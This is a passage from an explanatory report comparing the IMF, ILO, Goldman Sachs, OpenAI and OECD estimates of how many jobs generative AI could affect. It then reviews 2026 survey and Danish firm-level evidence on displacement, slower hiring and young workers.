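| 2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Mean plus standard deviation is at least 0.5 |
| 1 | Below 0.4 | Mean plus standard deviation is at least 0.5 |

The invented records clerk would be in gradient 4 (0.70 − 0.07 = 0.63) and the swimming teacher in gradient 1 (0.35 + 0.29 = 0.64). The labourer would not count as exposed. Gradient 4 corresponds closely to the old automation category, and gradient 1 to the old augmentation category.

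About a quarter of the world's workers are in one of the four gradients, but only 3.3 percent are in gradient 4. The share in any of the four is 34 percent in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. Gradient 4 contains 4.7 percent of women's employment and 2.4 percent of men's. In high-income countries, those shares are 9.6 and 3.5 percent.

The ILO changed both its scoring and its categories between 2023 and 2025, so the rise from 2.3 to 3.3 percent does not measure AI's progress over that period. The share of jobs with any exposure fell from 31.5 percent (counting the "big unknown" category) to about 24 percent. But the new cutoffs are fixed, so a future update with the same method could show the share growing. The current scores reflect the tools of late 2024, which were much less able to work independently than those of 2026.

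In the headline of *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), UN News described the exposed quarter of jobs as threatened but said the real risk was transformation, not replacement. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their figures as an upper limit on the employment that generative AI could affect if everyone adopted it fully. They add that even partial automation could reduce the number of workers an occupation needs.

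### Why 40 percent and 2.3 percent can both be right

The IMF's best-known figure, 40 percent, includes jobs that AI may improve, while the ILO's, 2.3 percent, covers only occupations in which generative AI could do almost everything. The ILO's 2023 total for any exposure, 31.5 percent, is a fairer comparison with the IMF's 40. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the IMF's wider definition of AI, which includes applications such as image recognition, and from its cutoff. The IMF sets that cutoff at the median, so half of all occupations count as highly exposed, whereas the ILO's 2025 rules count 112 occupations as exposed, about a quarter of those in ISCO-08.

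The IMF and the ILO differ more on jobs at risk of replacement. In advanced economies, the IMF puts 33 percent of employment in highly exposed jobs with low complementarity, while the ILO's automation share for high-income countries was 5.5 percent. The IMF's group includes any occupation that is in both the more exposed half and the less protected half, whereas the ILO requires evidence that AI could do most of an occupation's tasks. The IMF's group is therefore better understood as the workers with the least protection if AI spreads, and the ILO's as those whose present tasks AI could largely take over.

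The two methods also differ in which workers they treat as protected. The IMF's index can count a job as complementary even if AI could do most of its tasks, because mistakes would be serious or the training is long. The ILO mentions such barriers (a bank may not want AI to approve mortgages by itself) but leaves them out of its scores. The IMF rates professionals as a group high in complementarity, yet many of the software and finance occupations whose scores rose in 2025 are in the ILO's two highest gradients. The ILO's approach seems more informative about what AI can do now. The IMF's gives some indication of who will be allowed to keep making decisions, but it relies on a guess about public attitudes.

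Both the IMF and the ILO place office clerks among the jobs AI is more likely to replace. The IMF classes clerical workers as highly exposed with low complementarity, and general office clerks are one of only 13 occupations in the ILO's gradient 4. Construction labourers belong to ISCO-08's elementary occupations, most of which the IMF puts in its low-exposure group, so the outdoor work that raises their θ does not affect the headline figures. They are probably at or near the bottom of the ILO's index too, since the specialists heavily cut the scores of manual tasks. Construction ranks near the top only in the OECD's 27 percent estimate, which includes robots.

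### Whether the scores hold in poorer countries

Both institutions assume that people with the same job title do much the same work everywhere, but a secretary in a Ghanaian office without reliable internet may spend the day on quite different tasks. The IMF relies on American job descriptions. The ILO uses international ones, but a language model scored them, and the human corrections came largely from Poland. The researchers regard Poland as close to the upper limit of what other countries could automate.

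Pizzinelli and colleagues reply that differences in equipment rarely change the essential activities of an occupation, and that where they do, the classification already allows for it. For example, someone who makes goods by hand in a factory with few machines counts as a manufacturing labourer, not as a machine operator. In defence of the ILO's method, Gmyrek and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between occupation scores based on ISCO-08 tasks and those based on the more detailed Polish ones. The same model produced both sets, so the correlation shows that the scoring is stable but not that it is accurate in Ghana. Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands found that GPT-4's ratings of the prestige and social value of occupations correlated highly with those of people in the United Kingdom, though GPT-4 tended to give higher ratings. Agreement about prestige and social value in a rich country is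 weak evidence that GPT-4 can judge automation in a poor one.

Newer research supports the objection. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages*, a 2025 paper from the Polish research institute IBS, allows the tasks within an occupation to differ between countries. It puts workers' exposure to AI in low-income countries about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks.

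The ILO has since reached a similar conclusion about its own index. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a joint paper with the World Bank, compared what workers in 46 countries said they did. Even in highly exposed occupations, workers in poorer countries did less analytical work and more routine manual work. When the researchers adjusted exposure for these differences, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking, and Japan and Singapore rose. This evidence also has a gap. In many of the poorer countries, too many respondents had skipped the questions about reading, so the researchers had to estimate analytical work from computer use. Still, the two papers had similar findings, and the IMF's 26 percent for low-income countries is probably too high.

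AI could still affect poorer countries despite their lower exposure. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler also looked at internet access. In Mali 12 percent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them are online. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, about 67 million of the 442 million jobs in gradients 1 and 2, where AI is more likely to assist, are held by people without internet access. Workers in the two highest gradients are much more likely to be online. In low-income countries, 13 percent of university graduates work in those gradients, and 72 percent of that group are already online. These office jobs are scarce and comparatively well paid in poor countries, and in richer ones they were an important route into employment for women. AI could therefore affect clerks in a low-income country well before it helps shopkeepers and drivers.

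## Goldman Sachs's forecast of job losses and the evidence to 2026

Goldman Sachs published its figure of 300 million jobs in March 2023, before the other three institutions published theirs. The figure comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who signed the text, mainly wanted to know how much faster economies might grow, which required first estimating how much work AI could take over.

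### From work activities to 300 million jobs

Besides skills and abilities, O*NET rates general work activities by importance and, on a scale from 1 to 7, by difficulty. After reviewing earlier research, Goldman's economists judged that generative AI could take over 13 of 39 activities. Most of the 13 involve handling information, for example by finding, processing, analysing, recording or explaining it. The rest include scheduling, planning, administration and monitoring equipment.

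They also assumed that AI could do these activities only up to level 4. For compliance checks, for example, reviewing forms for completeness is level 1, evaluating a complicated insurance claim is level 4, and ruling on a complicated motion in court is level 6.

The exposed share of an occupation is the share of its activities that AI could do, weighted by importance and complexity. Suppose a job has five activities of equal weight, and two are among the 13, one at level 3 and one at level 6. Only the level 3 activity counts, so the exposed share is 20 percent. The economists also assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work.

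| Share of work exposed (percent) | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 25 | 24 |
| Group that includes office clerks | 46 | 45 |
| Managers | 32 | 29 |
| Group that includes construction labourers | 6 | 8 |

For the rest of the world, the economists adjusted these results for each country's mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies. They arrived at 18 percent of the world's work. If 300 million jobs are 18 percent of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion full-time jobs. But well over 3 billion people work worldwide, and 18 percent of them would be roughly 600 million. Hatzius and colleagues do not explain the smaller total in their text. They may have left out some countries, or converted part-time and irregular work into full-time jobs.

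In either case, the 300 million is an amount of work, not a number of people. If AI could do ten hours of a 40-hour week for each of four workers, that would add up to one full-time job, but AI could not do any of the four jobs alone. As an illustration, the economists assumed that AI would probably replace workers if it could do at least half of their job, help them if it could do 10 to 49 percent, and leave them unaffected if it could do less. On these assumptions, AI would replace 7 percent of US workers, help 63 percent and not affect 30 percent.

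The 7 percent is the closest thing in the report to a forecast of job losses, and it is not far from the ILO's 5.5 percent for high-income countries. The figure depends heavily on the cutoff. Office and administrative occupations average 46 percent, just under the cutoff, so lowering it slightly could move many more clerks into the replaced group. Construction labourers are almost certainly in the unaffected group, because the method excludes physical work.

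Goldman's economists also tested different limits on the difficulty of tasks AI could do. Assuming much less capable AI cut the exposed share of US work from 25 to 14 percent, while assuming much more capable AI raised it only to 27 percent. Their choice of 13 work activities limits that increase. They left out thinking creatively and working with computers, which O*NET also lists, although AI now writes a great deal of software. When they assumed that AI and robots together could take over physical tasks, the share was 35 percent.

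### The growth forecast

Hatzius and colleagues estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, roughly doubling its recent pace. The ten years would start once about half of businesses had adopted the technology. Generative AI could eventually raise annual world output by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion.

Most of this gain does not require anyone to lose a job. When the economists assumed no displacement, the gain was still 1.2 points, because the workers AI helped would produce more. In the main forecast, most of the displaced 7 percent find new work in slightly less productive jobs. The economists supported this with research by David Autor and others, who found that 60 percent of American workers were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But they also cited Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found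 that since the 1980s technology had displaced workers faster than it created new roles. They accepted that AI could therefore reduce demand for labour at first.

The economists left the forecast out of Goldman's baseline projections, and its range was wide, from 0.3 to about 3 points a year. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives a more cautious forecast by Briggs and Kodnani, which keeps the share of tasks in advanced economies at around 25 percent but puts the boost to US growth at 0.4 points by 2034. The OECD's estimate is similar. Its December 2026 *Economic Outlook* put the potential gain in productivity growth at 0.2 to 0.6 points a year if firms and workers use AI more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

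### OpenAI's extra conditions for job loss

Goldman's method goes straight from the share of exposed tasks to the replaced group. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, treats exposure as only the first of three conditions. He applied them to 921 US occupations:

1. Can AI do a large part of the work? If not, the occupation will see "less immediate change" (46 percent of jobs).
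2. If AI makes the service cheaper, will customers buy enough more of it to keep everyone employed? If so, the occupation may grow (12 percent).
3. If not, does the job still need a person, for legal, personal or physical reasons? If it does, the occupation will "reorganize", possibly with fewer workers (24 percent). If it does not, the occupation is at high automation risk (18 percent).

Court reporters show why the third condition matters. Some measures put them among the five most exposed occupations, but in most places the law still requires a human to certify the transcript.

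The second condition depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10 percent, and the price also falls by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 15 percent and employment rises by 3.5 percent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). With an elasticity of 0.4, sales rise by only 4 percent and employment falls by 6.4 percent (0.9 × 1.04 = 0.936). Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.1.

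This is a better account of job loss than exposure alone, but the data behind it are weak. Richmond used OpenAI's own language models to estimate the elasticities and assess whether each job needs a person. He calls the elasticities largely consistent with published research, but for teachers the model gave 0.3 to 0.45, while the study he cites found 0.72 in Wisconsin.

OpenAI's high-risk share is more than twice Goldman's 7 percent, even though OpenAI sets more conditions. This is likely because OpenAI uses a broader test of exposure, which counts any task that a language model could affect, alone or with other software. On that test, 90 percent of the working time in high-risk jobs is exposed. The two methods give similar results for clerks and for labourers. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists data-entry clerks and some administrative roles as examples of higher risk,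 and construction labourers as an example of less immediate change.

Richmond also checked whether unemployment had risen more in the riskier groups. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the rate rose from 3.3 to 3.6 percent in high-risk occupations, and from 4.5 to 5.1 percent in those with less immediate change. The comparison therefore showed no sign that AI was pushing up unemployment among the workers most at risk. But unemployed people are classed by their last occupation, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job. It also misses clerks who lost their jobs and found work elsewhere.

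### The OECD's evidence on displacement

Scarpetta had been Chief Economist for two months when the OECD published the June 2026 *Economic Outlook*. He supervised the report with four colleagues and signed its editorial, which discussed the energy crisis caused by the conflict in the Middle East and mentioned AI only as a source of investment. The finding on jobs was in the main text, where the OECD (2026) titled a chart "Labour market conditions remain broadly stable with limited signs of AI-related displacement".

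Lichtenberg (2026), in *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios*, quotes the OECD report as finding "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from firms' use of AI "at the industry level". In most economies, vacancies rose more in the industries most exposed to AI than in others over the year to April 2026. The OECD saw a shortage of workers with digital skills as an obstacle to adopting AI.

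The qualifier "at the industry level" matters because industry totals can miss displacement within an industry. If a bank cuts 50 clerks and hires 50 engineers, the total stays the same. Vacancy data have a similar problem, because the AI investment boom creates jobs in some of the same industries where AI might replace people.

In December the OECD likewise found no evidence so far that AI adoption had reduced overall employment, Xinhua reports. It also found that fewer than 10 percent of people used AI intensively at work every day, and that most firms with AI had not yet reorganised their work around it. If so, most of the effects that Goldman's economists described could not yet have happened in the period the data cover.

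The OECD's 2026 surveys give more direct evidence of decisions inside firms. They covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, though only workers were surveyed in Belgium and Poland. The OECD's first surveys, in 2022, covered only manufacturing and finance in seven countries.

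The OECD published the employment results on 1 December 2026 in *The employment impact of AI*. Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper report whose title means "AI rarely leads to dismissals", gives the main numbers:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Employers using AI that increased their staff in the past year | 39 percent |
| Employers using AI that reduced their staff | 11 percent |
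| Other employers that reduced their staff | 12 percent |
| Employers using AI that expect no effect on staff numbers in the next year | 71 percent |
| Workers who knew of AI-related cuts at their employer | 8 percent |
| Workers seriously worried about losing their job to AI within a year | 16 percent |

The first three rows include staff changes for any reason, so they do not show the effect of AI. Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster. When asked about the role of AI, few firms whose staff numbers had changed called it a main reason for cuts.

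Firms that linked job cuts to AI often made them by not hiring. Kommersant reports that 38 percent of these firms had frozen recruitment, 28 percent had dismissed people and 31 percent had done both. Of these firms, 47 percent said that beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. The OECD also concluded that low-skilled workers and people at large employers appeared to face a larger risk.

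S&P Global asked companies more directly about AI's effect on jobs over the past 12 months, and the result was less favourable. The share of private-sector firms reporting job losses was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. Firms had cut roles in administration and office support, among others, and new positions only partly offset these cuts. However, the survey measure counts firms rather than jobs, so a company that lost two jobs counts as much as one that lost 200.

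### What executives and workers report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

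If Goldman's 7 percent displacement were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to 2.1 percent in three years, three times the 0.7 percent cut the executives predicted. The comparison is rough, because Goldman expected most displaced workers to find other jobs, while the executives were predicting the size of their own firms. Executives are well placed to report deliberate cuts, but they are less likely to notice people they would have hired without AI. A survey of existing firms also misses firms that have closed.

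Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed adults that covered the years 2023 to 2026. The poll put job losses from AI at about 3 percent of workers and moves into roles created by AI at 6 percent. It included only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost one and was still out of work.

### Slower hiring in Denmark

The best evidence on hiring, from Denmark's central bank, is less reassuring. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined an official survey of firms' technology use with a register of every wage payment in the country to identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and follow their staff month by month. They estimated each firm's trend in 2021 and 2022, measured how far the firm later departed from it, and compared that departure with those of firms in the same industry that did not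 use AI.

By late 2025, employment at the adopting firms had fallen about 11 percent further below its earlier path than employment at the other firms. All of the gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, where it was about 15 percent. At adopting firms, employment was 25 percent below its earlier path in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent below in other occupations. The drop was sharper among young, university-educated workers. Wages did not change.

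The firms did this by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. For example, a firm with 50 employees might have been on course to have 60 by late 2025. If it ended up 15 percent below that, it would have 51. Its manager could truthfully tell the OECD that the firm had grown, and might tell Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect. The surveys and the Danish data can therefore both be right.

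The Danish result is harder to reconcile with the OECD's finding that people at large employers face more risk. One possible explanation is that a large firm is more likely to have made at least one AI-related cut, even if its total headcount stays the same. Bonin and colleagues found that large firms that adopted AI had moved employment from exposed to less exposed occupations, while their overall size stayed on its earlier trend.

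They do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm may adopt AI and slow its hiring for the same reason, such as an expectation of weaker sales. Many firms also grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, as economies recovered from the pandemic. If the firms that later adopted AI grew faster than their competitors in those years, some of the later gap could be a return to normal. The gap is concentrated in exposed occupations, which makes AI a plausible part of the explanation, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

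Such a change is easy to miss in less detailed data. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the plausible range ran from an 8 percent fall to a 5 percent rise. The slowdown also did not show up in national employment, because the small adopters employed too few people. Employment fell in the more exposed industries, but AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the difference between them and less exposed industries.

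### Young workers

Slower hiring hurts people looking for their first job most, since those already employed keep their jobs. Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, according to a CIO Dive report on Stanford University's annual review of AI. Lichtenberg writes that unemployment among people aged 20 to 30 in AI-exposed jobs rose by about 3 percentage points in 2025, though he gives no source.

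Both figures fit the Danish results and what employers told the OECD about beginners. Neither isolates the effect of AI, because technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and such cuts usually affect junior staff first. Job prospects for software developers are also a poor guide to those for office clerks. Richmond estimates that demand for software rises strongly when prices fall, so developer employment could still grow, but he expects much less new demand for routine clerical work.
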